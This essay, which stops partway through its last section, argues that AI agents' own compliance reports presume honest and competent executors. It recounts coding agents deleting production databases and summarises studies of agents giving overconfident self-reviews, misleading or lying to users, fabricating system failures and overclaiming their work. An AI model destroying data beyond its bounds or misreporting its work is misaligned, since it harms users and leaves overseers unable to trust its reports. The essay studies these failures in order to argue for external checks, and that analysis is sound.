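# Why self-certified compliance presumes an honest and competent executor

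## What self-certification is and what it takes for granted

In self-certification, the party that does a job also supplies the evidence that it followed the rules. Taxpayers declare their own income, and manufacturers of many kinds of goods declare that their products meet the safety standard. This saves the cost of an inspector, but how well it works depends on how accurate the declarations are. A similar arrangement is now common with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agent works unobserved, then reports what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of 5,851 recorded sessions of coding agents, describes how developers usually respond. They read the agent's summary, perhaps glance at the changed files, and move on.

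A system that reports on its own compliance may fail to notice that it broke a limit, or it may notice and report that it complied. Anyone who relies on the report therefore assumes that the system is competent and honest. Relying on a lock, a gateway or an inspector seems to require neither assumption about the system, so many people conclude that external checks are safer.

### A maintenance agent and its bound

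A hypothetical company has two sets of computers: staging machines, where engineers try out changes, and production machines, which serve customers. The company gives routine maintenance to an AI agent that is allowed to change staging machines but never production ones. The agent does 10,000 jobs and changes a production machine in 200 of them. Every job ends with a report that includes a line on whether the agent stayed in scope.

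The agent here is the *executor*, the system (it could also be an autonomous vehicle) that carries out a task or an approved plan. The restriction is an *operating bound*, a declared limit on where, when or how the executor may act, and a *breach* is any action or state of the executor outside that bound. Since one job may contain hundreds of actions, the company also needs a rule for counting breaches. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gives security-testing agents tasks that they can finish only by leaving the permitted scope. Each command scores one if it violates the scope and zero if it does not, and the whole run takes the highest score of any command in it. The maintenance example follows the same rule, so the 200 breaches are 200 jobs with at least one forbidden change. The agent's beliefs and intentions do not affect the count.

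The *compliance report* needs more care because an agent leaves several records. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich separate the plan the agent states beforehand, the log of commands it actually ran, and its report at the end. The surrounding software keeps the log, and the agent writes the plan and the report. In the sessions the two researchers studied, a report mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. Omissions are normal, since nobody wants a summary that lists every file the agent opened, so an action's absence from the report tells the reader very little. This is why the maintenance agent has to answer the scope question in every report.

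If the company accepts that answer as its evidence that the agent stayed within the bound, it practises self-certification. *External enforcement* is a check that can block, stop or undo a breach and is carried out by something other than the executor. The *enforcer* is the component, person or body that carries out the check. For the maintenance agent, the enforcer might be a gateway that all its commands must pass through and that blocks any change addressed to a production machine.

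The example is invented, but it resembles a reported incident. In April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental firms. According to the founder's account, reported by Tom's Hardware, the agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single command to the hosting provider. Gizmodo reproduced a text in which the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this.

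### Why a report is testimony

Philosophers call it testimony when a person comes to believe something because someone else said it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) describes the central question as when someone's word alone is enough to justify belief, given that speakers sometimes assert falsehoods and are sometimes insincere. A company that reads a compliance report is in the hearer's position, because it did not see the job and has someone else's statement about it.

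*Against Gullibility*, a 1994 paper by the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, asks what a hearer must know about a speaker to get from "she asserted that P" to "P". Fricker's opponents hold that hearers may trust any speaker, without assessment, until strong evidence of untrustworthiness turns up. She calls that a charter for the gullible. On her own account, a speaker is trustworthy with respect to an utterance if and only if she is sincere, meaning that she believes what she asserts, and competent on the matter at that moment. She is competent if, were she sincerely to assert that P, P would be the case. If a trustworthy speaker asserts that P, it follows that P. Both conditions are needed because a competent speaker may still lie and a sincere one may be mistaken.

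Trustworthiness in this sense applies only to one statement on one subject, so an agent that is excellent at repairing databases may still be unreliable about which environment an address belongs to. It must also be a fact about the speaker that the hearer can know without first knowing whether P is true. An engineer who compares the log with the list of production machines will find out whether the report was right, but the report then adds nothing to what the engineer knows.

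Fricker lets hearers assume that a speaker is sincere, provided they stay alert for signs of duplicity. They may assume competence only on everyday matters, such as the speaker's own name or what she had for breakfast, where we know from common sense that people are nearly always right. On other subjects, hearers need some specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. Fricker adds that insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner, whereas an honest false belief is harder to spot. Michaelian (2010) disputes the value of this alertness in *In defence of gullibility*, arguing that research on the detection of deception implies that hearers who monitor speakers do about as well as hearers who trust blindly.

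That dispute is about how well hearers can detect untrustworthiness, and the definition holds whichever side is right. The defaults, however, rest on common knowledge about people, and it isn't obvious that any of it applies to an AI agent. The agent's report has no tone of voice, and the agent may or may not find it easy to tell whether it touched production.

In this argument, an executor notices a breach if it has access to the information that the breach took place when it writes the report. It is honest to the extent that it then reports what it noticed. The argument requires only these definitions, so it doesn't depend on whether software can be sincere or believe anything.

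### The argument in five premises

With these terms the case against self-certification runs as follows.

1. A breach comes to light through self-report only if the executor notices it and then reports it.
2. Noticing can fail through *misperception*, a false belief about the situation, the bound or the executor's own action, which the executor holds without any aim to mislead.
3. Reporting can fail through *strategic misreporting*, a false or incomplete report that the executor gives because of the effect it will have on the reader.
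4. An external check on the action depends neither on the executor's noticing nor on its reporting.
5. So external enforcement needs only the *integrity of the enforcer*: the enforcer applies the bound as it was set, and the executor cannot alter, bypass or influence it.

Premise 1 concerns only one way a breach can come to light. A customer whose data vanished may also reveal it. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about what can happen, not how often. The maintenance agent might mistake a production address for a staging one, or it might know what it changed and leave that out because a clean report closes the job.

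*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that bears on the first and fourth premises. In its example, an agent sends emails, each of which needs a grant, meaning a recorded permission that a person has approved. In one possible history, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with grants. In another, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Compliant" would be wrong in the second history and "in violation" would be wrong in the first, so an auditor who must never be wrong can only answer "undecidable".

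More generally, no sound rule can certify compliance from the records an auditor reads if an unrecorded violation could always have occurred without changing them. Cryptographic signatures do not help, because they protect only entries that exist. The proof holds regardless of why *c* is missing, since the auditor receives the same log whether the agent overlooked the email or hid it.

Suppose we add a mail gateway that the agent cannot alter. It records *c*, so the two histories no longer look alike. This is the idea behind premise 4, but Zhao adds that the independent record supports a finding of compliance only if it is complete, for instance because every email has to pass through the gateway. Experimenters also use independent records to find out what agents did. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) counted rule violations from audit logs and the state of the server,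 without relying on the agents' reports. The words "on the action" in premise 4 also matter. A manager who signs off the compliance report is a second person, but if she sees only the report, her signature depends on the executor's noticing and reporting as much as the report does.

Premise 5 is the most contestable of the five. It is presented as a conclusion from the other four, but it could be false even if they are all true. Premise 4 removes the requirements that the executor be competent and honest, but it does not establish premise 5's claim that only one requirement is left. For example, a gateway that nobody can bribe or bypass may still hold an outdated list of which machines are in production.

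### What a clean report is worth

Zhao's auditor must never be wrong, and few companies hold themselves to that. They want to know how much a report should reassure them, which calls for rates. Let *c* stand for competence, the share of its breaches that the executor notices, and *h* for honesty, the share of noticed breaches that it reports. Then

share of breaches reported = *c* × *h*.

The product is exact without assuming that noticing and reporting are independent, because *h* counts only breaches the executor has already noticed. It is also lower than either factor suggests. Suppose the maintenance agent notices 70% of its breaches and reports 60% of those. Of the 200 breaches, it notices 140 and reports 84, or 42% of the total, and the company doesn't hear about the other 116. Perfect honesty would raise the share reported only to 70%.

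Most of what the company reads, however, is clean reports, so it will want to know the chance that a job with a clean report contained a breach after all. Let *b* be the breach rate, here 200 in 10,000 or 0.02, and suppose there are no false alarms: the agent never reports a breach that did not happen. Clean reports then come from two sources. Every job without a breach produces one, and these jobs make up a share 1 − *b* of the total. Jobs with a breach produce one whenever the breach goes unreported, which adds a share *b*(1 − *ch*). The chance of a breach given a clean report is the second share divided by the sum of both:

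*b*(1 − *ch*) / (*b*(1 − *ch*) + 1 − *b*).

For the maintenance agent this comes to 116 / (116 + 9,800), or about 1.17%, down from the company's estimate of 2% before it opened the report. A clean report multiplies the odds of a breach by 1 − *ch*, which is 0.58 here.

| *c* | *h* | Breaches reported, of 200 | Breaches hidden | Chance of a breach given a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
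| 0.9 | 0.9 | 162 | 38 | 0.39% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 84 | 116 | 1.17% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 54 | 146 | 1.47% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 150 | 1.51% |
| 0 | any | 0 | 200 | 2% |

The entries in the last column are all small because breaches are rare, so they should not be reassuring. In the bottom row, the agent notices nothing and writes "stayed in scope" after every job, yet 98% of its reports are true. A company that grades reports by how often they are true will rate this agent highly. Where a single breach can wipe out a customer database, the number of hidden breaches is a better guide.

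The company also cannot work out *c* and *h* from the reports. The number of admitted breaches, 84, is the product of *b*, *c*, *h* and the number of jobs. An agent that breached its bound 84 times and admitted every breach would produce the same 84 admissions and 9,916 clean reports as one that breached it 840 times and admitted a tenth of them. The first agent's clean reports would all be true, but 756 of the second's would be false. To tell these agents apart, the company would have to count breaches some other way, for at least a sample of the jobs. A company relying on self-certification would not have the figure of 200 used in the example.

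### Restraint, monitoring and certification

An agent "policing itself" can mean self-restraint, self-monitoring or self-certification. *Self-restraint* is keeping to the bound, and the breach rate *b* measures how often the executor fails to do so. *Self-monitoring* is watching for its own breaches, and *c* measures how well it does this. *Self-certification* is the reader accepting the executor's report of what it found as the evidence. This relies on monitoring and honesty, and an executor can be good at both but poor at restraint, or the reverse.

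Suppose one agent breaches its bound in one job in a thousand and always writes "in scope", while another breaches its bound in one job in five and reports 95% of those breaches. The first agent's reports are worthless as evidence because the chance of a breach is 0.1% both before and after reading one. A clean report from the second agent lowers the chance from 20% to about 1.2%, so its reports are very informative. The company would still do better to hire the first agent, because it breaches its bound far less often.

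In a case from July 2026, an agent's restraint failed but its report was accurate. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's post about an agent, Claude Opus 5, that had direct access to the live database of a personal web project. The agent ran a database tool and entered the live database in the slot meant for a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the tool empties before use. The tool reset all 22 tables. Some minutes later, the agent interrupted its routine updates to say that it had to stop and check for damage. It then reported, in the words quoted in the article's title, that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. The agent had noticed the breach and reported it unasked, which is all that self-certification could have achieved for this one breach. The developer still had to rebuild the site from backups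 and other surviving data.

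## Competence: how an honest executor certifies a breach as compliance

If the maintenance agent is perfectly honest, it reports every breach it notices, so *h* equals 1 and the share of breaches reported is *c*. Its reports contain no lies, but many may still be false. If the agent changed a production machine believing it was a staging machine, it will honestly write "stayed in scope".

### From sensing to memory

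To report correctly, the executor has to sense the situation, classify it, know what the bound means, compare the situation with that bound, and still have the result when it writes the report.

A software agent learns about its surroundings from the output of its tools. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) lists failed requests to other programs and noisy tool data among the sources of error unrelated to what the underlying model knows. The maintenance agent might request a list of the machines in a group, receive only the first page, and then apply a change to the whole group, including a production machine on the second page.

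Classification means working out what situation the data show. In 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis because, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo planned to add software to detect such zones, which suggests that the existing software did not do so reliably. If the software classifies a closed zone as open road, it finds no violation to report. In November, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a further recall over closed freeway lanes.

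An executor can also misread the rule even when it understands the situation. If staging and production share a database server, it is unclear whether "never change production machines" covers that server, and an agent that reads the rule narrowly will change it without hesitation. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) separates an agent's confidence in its action from its uncertainty about the request. An agent told to find a shirt, with no color or size, may be unsure because there are many shirts or because the request is incomplete, and a single confidence score mixes the two. Matsnev left necessary details out of half the tasks in two benchmarks and scored agents on whether they asked for clarification when they needed it, penalizing both missed gaps and needless questions. In a simulated household, agents that reported confidence and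 uncertainty separately scored 73% higher, averaged over five models, than agents that reported a single figure.

Comparison can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads, its cars might detect a flooded lane they might be unable to cross but only slow down, when the hazard called for stopping.

Finally, the executor has to remember its earlier doubts when it writes its report. In one of the standard setups that Matsnev tested, the agent is prompted at every step for its confidence and concerns, but its answers are not saved in the history it reads later. An agent that was unsure about an address at step 12 may then write its report at step 200 with no record of the doubt. Another setup keeps the answers in the history, so the agent can still consider them at the end.

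### One error causes the breach and hides it

An honest executor goes through most of this chain twice, first to decide whether an action is allowed and again to report on it. The second pass usually reuses the first pass's list of machines and reading of the rule, so it isn't an independent check. If the agent has mislabeled a production machine as "staging", it relies on that label both when it makes the change and when it later certifies compliance.

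Accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence about *c*. The company could test the agent on a thousand addresses and find that it identifies nearly all of them correctly. But *c* concerns only the jobs that contain a breach, and those are far from a random sample. Most of those breaches may have happened because the agent misidentified the machine.

Suppose that the agent misidentifies the machine in 1.5% of its 10,000 jobs, each time taking production for staging. This causes 150 of the 200 breaches. In 10 of these jobs something later contradicts the mistake, such as a customer's name in an error message, and the agent notices what it has done. The other 50 breaches are slips: the agent knows which machine is which but, for instance, pastes the wrong address into a command. Rereading its commands exposes most slips, because its beliefs about the machines are correct, and it notices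 40 of them. Then

*c* = (10 + 40) / (150 + 50) = 0.25.

An agent that checks 10,000 machines, 200 of which have breaches, can be right about 98.5% of them and still notice only 50 of its breaches, a quarter of the total. Because it is honest, it reports all 50. It also writes 9,950 clean reports, and 150 of those are false. The chance of a breach given a clean report is therefore 150 / 9,950, or about 1.5%, down from 2%.

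If the agent identified every machine again from scratch before writing its report, and was right 98.5% of the time even on the machines it had wrongly changed, it would miss about 3 of the 200 breaches. Almost all of the difference between that and 150 hidden breaches arises because the second pass inherits the errors of the first.

The calculation also shows what *c* depends on. Let *s* be the share of breaches that come from misperception. If the executor notices a share *c*ₘ of those and a share *c*ₛ of its slips, then

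*c* = *s* × *c*ₘ + (1 − *s*) × *c*ₛ.

In the example, *s* is 0.75, *c*ₘ is about 0.07 and *c*ₛ is 0.8. The agent catches most slips, but slips account for only a quarter of the breaches.

### Agents that fail and predict success

The figures 10 and 40 are invented. The closest measurements cover failed work rather than broken bounds, but they do test whether agents recognize their own errors. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 hard programming tasks to agents built on three leading models of the time. Each task required changes to about four files on average. The agents solved 35% of the tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex, 27% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% with Gemini 3 Pro.

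For each task, another agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the task and the existing code but could not run anything. It also gave estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change and could explore the altered code. In a variant of this review, the agent was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

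The reviews after the task were far too optimistic. The average estimated chance of success was 73% for GPT, 61% for Claude and 77% for Gemini, but Gemini's agents succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made during the work seemed more promising at first, because confidence fell in 71% of the GPT tasks and 97% of the Claude tasks. However, it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was almost no help in telling them apart.

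The final reviews tended to be worse than the forecasts at telling good work from bad, even though the reviews had strictly more information to draw on. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The forecasts scored 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini, while the reviews scored 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51 respectively. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own, but the forecasts scored higher for all three models.

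Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change anchors the reviewer. In one task, adding a dark-mode option to a web browser, the forecasting agent pointed out that success depended on knowing an exact name used inside another program, and put the chance of success at 45%. The reviewing agent saw well-organized code and put it at 82%, but the change failed. The reviewing agent had not done the work itself, yet the error was still hard to discover because the resulting code looked like evidence that all was well.

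For a rough analogue of *c*, suppose a company treats every estimate of 70% or more as a clean report. The standard reviews gave such an estimate to 72% of the failed tasks, so they would have flagged 28%. This is close to the maintenance agent's 25% only by coincidence. A changed production machine may be easier to recognize than a subtle bug, and an agent that did the work may remember things that a separate reviewer never saw.

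The instruction to hunt for bugs cut the 72% to 45%. Some of this improvement came from general pessimism. With GPT, the bug-hunting reviews lowered the estimates by 12 points on failed tasks and by 11 on successful ones, so they added almost nothing to its ability to tell the two apart. With Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, but the differences were again not statistically significant. An agent that reports a breach after every job has a *c* of 1, but its reports are useless to a company checking compliance.

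Nor is it obvious that a different model would supply the fresh look that the maintenance agent lacks. When the three models made their forecasts, they agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those agreements were correct. Partiality toward their own work does not explain the optimism either. In a small comparison of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. (False beliefs that suit the executor are a separate problem from plain error.)

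### Why stated confidence runs ahead of success

The length of the work partly explains this. Zhang and colleagues argue that an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can "poison" everything after it and leave an agent highly confident in a wrong result. If a job has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of going right, provided the earlier ones did, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time. An agent that judges the job by its last step will still report 95%. The maintenance agent identifies the machine near the start, and if it gets this wrong, dozens of later commands may still run without errors on the wrong machine.

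Zhang and colleagues also measured the average gap between agents' stated confidence and their actual success. It was 12 percentage points on a set of short factual questions, 45 on difficult science questions and 66 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The agents' confidence did not fall nearly as much as their success, so it was least reliable on the hardest questions.

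Later work suggests that some of the missing information exists inside the model. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026), Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla tried to predict whether agents would complete tasks in a command line, a database and a programming language. They used three small open models and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. In all nine combinations of model and task, one of these classifiers told successes from failures better than methods that used only the probabilities of the words the model produced. For the largest model on command-line tasks, the best method using activations scored 0.81 on the measure described above, compared with 0.63 for the average word probability and 0.74 for the method of Zhang and colleagues, which tracks word probabilities over the whole job.

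An agent whose activations reveal its failure notices that failure, in the sense of *c*, only if it can use the information when it writes its report. The researchers trained the classifiers to read the activations using hundreds of examples whose outcomes they already knew, and they did not ask the agents how confident they were, so the study leaves open whether the agents could have reported what the classifiers found. If the agents could learn to do so, for instance through calibration training, *c* would rise without any improvement in their work.

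### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires vehicles to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its warning signals on. This is an operating bound for self-driving cars, and Waymo's cars repeatedly broke it in Austin in the autumn of 2025. In its November 20 letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the city's school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In one, a Waymo car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

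The Austin school district found these passes on its own bus cameras, which film vehicles that pass illegally. It reviewed the video because of a case involving a Waymo car in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A media report about the Atlanta car had also led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A district police official told FOX 7 that none of the district's bus drivers had reported the cars.

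Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in a December filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). By Waymo's account, the cars had stopped for the bus, or were stopping, when the software determined that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. They then moved off to clear the path while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. The fault first appeared after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do.

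So the software detected the bus and yielded to it, but then misjudged whom the car was obstructing. The filing does not show whether any car recorded its departure as a violation. A compliance check that relied on the same judgment would have concluded that the car was right to get out of the way.

Waymo found part of the problem itself. Its field monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on September 22 and then drove on, and in October its engineers traced a rising rate of such events across the fleet to the fault. No single car could have detected that rise. NHTSA wanted to learn how well this monitoring worked. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus and how the company first learned of each incident. The first answer would help establish how the cars perform in ordinary encounters, and the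 second would approximate *c* for the company as a whole. NHTSA's latest summary marks both Waymo's own incident count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

In a later incident, the false belief came from a person. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car detected enough to ask, as a competent executor should. But the wrong answer would also have made a report of compliance look better supported,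 because a human had confirmed that this was not a school bus with active signals.

Waymo installed its fix between November 5 and 17, 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo, when announcing the recall, said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient to improve safety. By then the school district had counted five illegal passes since Waymo's November 5 letter assuring it that updates were in place, though some of those cars may not yet have received the fix. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. Opening an inquiry does not establish that the fix failed, and Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo as saying it has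 received no citations since March.

### Fewer breaches and a higher share noticed

Errors may well become too rare to worry about as agents misidentify fewer machines and cars misjudge fewer buses. That would improve the breach rate *b*, but how much a clean report adds depends on *c*, which can fall while *b* improves.

Suppose a newer maintenance agent misidentifies the machine in 0.3% of jobs, causing 30 breaches, and still notices one in fifteen of them. Its slips drop from 50 to 2, and it notices both. It now notices 4 of its 32 breaches, so *c* has halved to 12.5%. There is some reason to expect this pattern, because careless errors are probably the easiest both to avoid and to notice. The breaches that remain after an improvement may therefore increasingly be the ones where the situation misled the agent.

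The company could instead keep the old agent and, at the end of the job, have it check each machine against an inventory that someone else maintains. Suppose this exposes 135 of the 150 misidentifications and changes nothing else.

| Agent | Breaches | Noticed | *c* | Chance of a breach before the report | Chance after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 50 | 25% | 2% | 1.51% |
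| Newer, with fewer errors | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 0.32% | 0.28% |
| Original, with inventory check | 200 | 175 | 87.5% | 2% | 0.25% |

A clean report from the newer agent is about as safe to accept as one from the old agent with the inventory, but the company would know almost as much without the newer agent's report.

Greater capability could also raise *c*. A better model might consult the inventory without being told to, or realize what an odd error message implies. The agent that emptied a live database in July 2026 checked for damage and found 22 empty tables, which are hard to reconcile with the belief that the command had touched only a scratch copy. But many breaches leave no such evidence. If a change to a production machine works as intended and no customer complains, even a very capable agent may have no reason to look again.

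There is little direct evidence on whether *c* rises with capability. Kaddour and colleagues saw no clear pattern in overconfidence across their three models, which newer ones have since replaced. GPT solved the most tasks, but its reviews overestimated success by 39 points, compared with 34 for Claude. A comparison of three models that differ in design and training cannot settle the question. Companies also tend to give harder work to better agents, and Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap between confidence and success on the hardest questions. An agent could therefore get better at noticing its breaches on any fixed set of jobs while *c* stays the same on the jobs it actually does.

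## Honesty: reports shaped by their effect on the reader

The maintenance agent notices 50 of its 200 breaches, and the calculations so far have assumed that it honestly reports all 50. If it reports only 60% of them, the company learns of 30 breaches and remains unaware of the other 170, of which the agent missed 150 and withheld 20. The 20 withheld breaches are a different problem from the 150 missed ones, because whether the agent reports them may depend on what the company would do in response.

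### Telling a strategic report from a mistaken one

Suppose the agent has changed a production database server and its report does not mention this. The agent may have mistaken the server for a staging machine, which is plain error. It may have left the change out along with thirty others to keep the report short. It may have written that it "updated the affected servers", which is true but too vague to be useful. Or it may have left the change out because an engineer who read about it would reopen the job, which is strategic misreporting. The company often cannot tell from the text which of these happened, because a strategic executor can use omission and vague wording as well as false statements.

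A dishonest report, unlike a mistaken one, would have changed if the reader's reaction had been different. An agent that mistakes the server for a staging machine writes the same thing whether the company rewards admissions or punishes them. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar comparison in a formal definition. An agent that conceals or distorts something it privately observed does so strategically if this raises its own expected payoff and leaves the system as a whole no better off than a truthful report would. This definition can be applied without reading the agent's thoughts, but only if the agent's payoff is known, and for a language model it is often unclear.

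A report can mislead without containing a false statement. In an experiment in *Trilemma* (2026), an agent acting for an employee could get what the employee wanted only by misleading someone, revealing a confidential reason, or refusing to explain. Of 100 agents, 30 made false claims and another 34 misled through misdirection, so a count of false statements would have missed more than half of the agents that deceived.

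### Why honesty depends on the reader

Competence varies from job to job, but it does not depend on how the company will respond to a breach. Honesty can. If the company thanks the agent for an admission and repairs the server, the agent gains little by hiding the change. If the company marks the job as failed, an agent that aims to complete jobs has a reason to report compliance, at least where the company is unlikely to find out some other way. (Audits and penalties work by changing this calculation.)

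*The Confidence Game* (2026) models such a case mathematically. An agent privately learns whether a task is easy or hard for it, then reports high or low confidence to the user. It gains from calling an easy task hard only with a user who responds at least as well to low confidence as to high confidence. Ordinary users never respond that way, and a user could come to do so only if she thought the agent was at most 50% likely to be honest. Whether the agent gains from this false report therefore depends on who reads it.

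In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) of J.P. Morgan AI Research showed that an agent's honesty can depend heavily on its circumstances. They had GPT-4o, an older model, play a bank employee whose rules blocked the customer's request, while a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. At first the agent could refer the customer elsewhere, step out of its role or share the information it had, and it never invented a system failure in 360 turns. The researchers then removed these options one by one. With none left, the agent made up technical faults in 71 of 240 turns. The harshest instructions included sample excuses and left fabrication as the only reply that satisfied every rule, so this rate doesn't indicate how often the agent would fabricate in ordinary use. But a company that tested the agent only under the mild conditions would have estimated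 its fabrication rate at zero.

The average value of *h* can also hide a failure to report the most serious breaches. Suppose that 40 of the maintenance agent's 200 breaches destroy customer data and the other 160 are harmless, and that the agent notices a quarter of each. It reports 30 of the 40 harmless breaches it noticed and none of the 10 damaging ones. Overall, *h* is still 0.6. An engineer who tests the agent with harmless breaches will measure 0.75, but *h* is 0 for breaches that destroy data. Before reading any report, the company should put the chance of data loss in a given job at 40 in 10,000, or 0.400%. After a clean report, it should raise that estimate slightly, to 40 in 9,970, or 0.401%, because the jobs the report rules out all had harmless breaches.

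### When a certificate carries no information

If the agent never admits a breach, all 10,000 jobs end with a clean report.

| *h* | Breaches reported, of 50 noticed | Clean reports | Breaches behind them | Chance of a breach given a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 9,950 | 150 | 1.51% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 9,970 | 170 | 1.71% |
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

With *h* at 0, the company is back at the 2% it started from. For any certificate, let *p* be the chance that a job with a breach receives one, and *q* the chance that a job without a breach does. Receiving a certificate multiplies the odds of a breach by *p*/*q*, so the odds don't change if the two chances are equal. An agent that certifies every job has *p* = *q* = 1. An agent that certifies nine jobs in ten at random has *p* = *q* = 0.9, and its certificates are just as worthless, although its occasional refusals might make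 it look careful.

Competence cannot make such a certificate reliable. When *h* is 0, an agent that notices all 200 breaches writes the same 10,000 clean reports as one that notices none.

### Volkswagen's test mode

A product test can fail in the same way. If a car would pass whether or not it keeps to the limit in everyday use, passing is no evidence that it does.

In the United States, carmakers must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their vehicles meet emission standards. One standard limited nitrogen oxides, a pollutant linked to respiratory disease, to 0.043 grams per kilometer. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three certified diesel cars on public roads with portable measuring equipment. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle on rollers in a California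 state laboratory, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometer, well within the limit. On the road, the first car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads.

Innocent explanations such as a fault or a cold engine were already unlikely. The researchers had read the cars' diagnostic computers beforehand and found no fault codes, and they ran the road tests with warm engines. The official cycle includes a cold start, when emissions are normally higher. However, on a drive of nearly 4,000 km, the second car kept within the limit on flat stretches under cruise control. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars and did not name the makes. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters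 as Volkswagens.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars in the United States with software that recognized the published test cycles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. When the software detected a test, the car ran its emission controls fully. At other times it cut them back, and nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the standard. In 2014 Volkswagen's engineers improved the detection by having the software check the angle of the steering wheel. The company told regulators that this update dealt with durability and emissions problems.

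After the road study, regulators asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, the company answered with data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical problems. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. That notice covered four-cylinder cars. The timeline in the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists a second notice, about larger engines, on November 2. Volkswagen officials did not tell the agency until November 19 that all the company's three-liter diesels sold in the US since 2009 had such software too. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that one of Volkswagen's three felony convictions was for importing cars using false statements about their compliance.

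People at Volkswagen intended the deception, and the cars carried it out. If the company and its cars together count as the executor, *c* was 1 for this breach because engineers had designed it, and *h* was 0 until outsiders measured the result. The laboratory test did not distinguish rigged cars from clean ones, even when the state ran it, because both passed. The road study revealed the deception because it measured the cars in conditions that the software classified as ordinary driving.

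### Reviews that agents did not finish

No court has examined the intentions of an AI agent, and most evidence about agents' reports doesn't show what the agents intended. For example, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) presents OverclaimBench, a test of whether agents that review a collection of files truthfully report how much they read.

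The agents had five jobs: a security audit, a review of computing infrastructure, a decision on whether to release payment software, a check of mathematical proofs, and a work plan for a software team. Each job involved 100 to 519 files, whose text fit within every model's context window. The researchers did not break any tools or pressure the agents to lie, and they asked the agents to state how they had scoped the review. They also planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a billing service that stored full payment card numbers.

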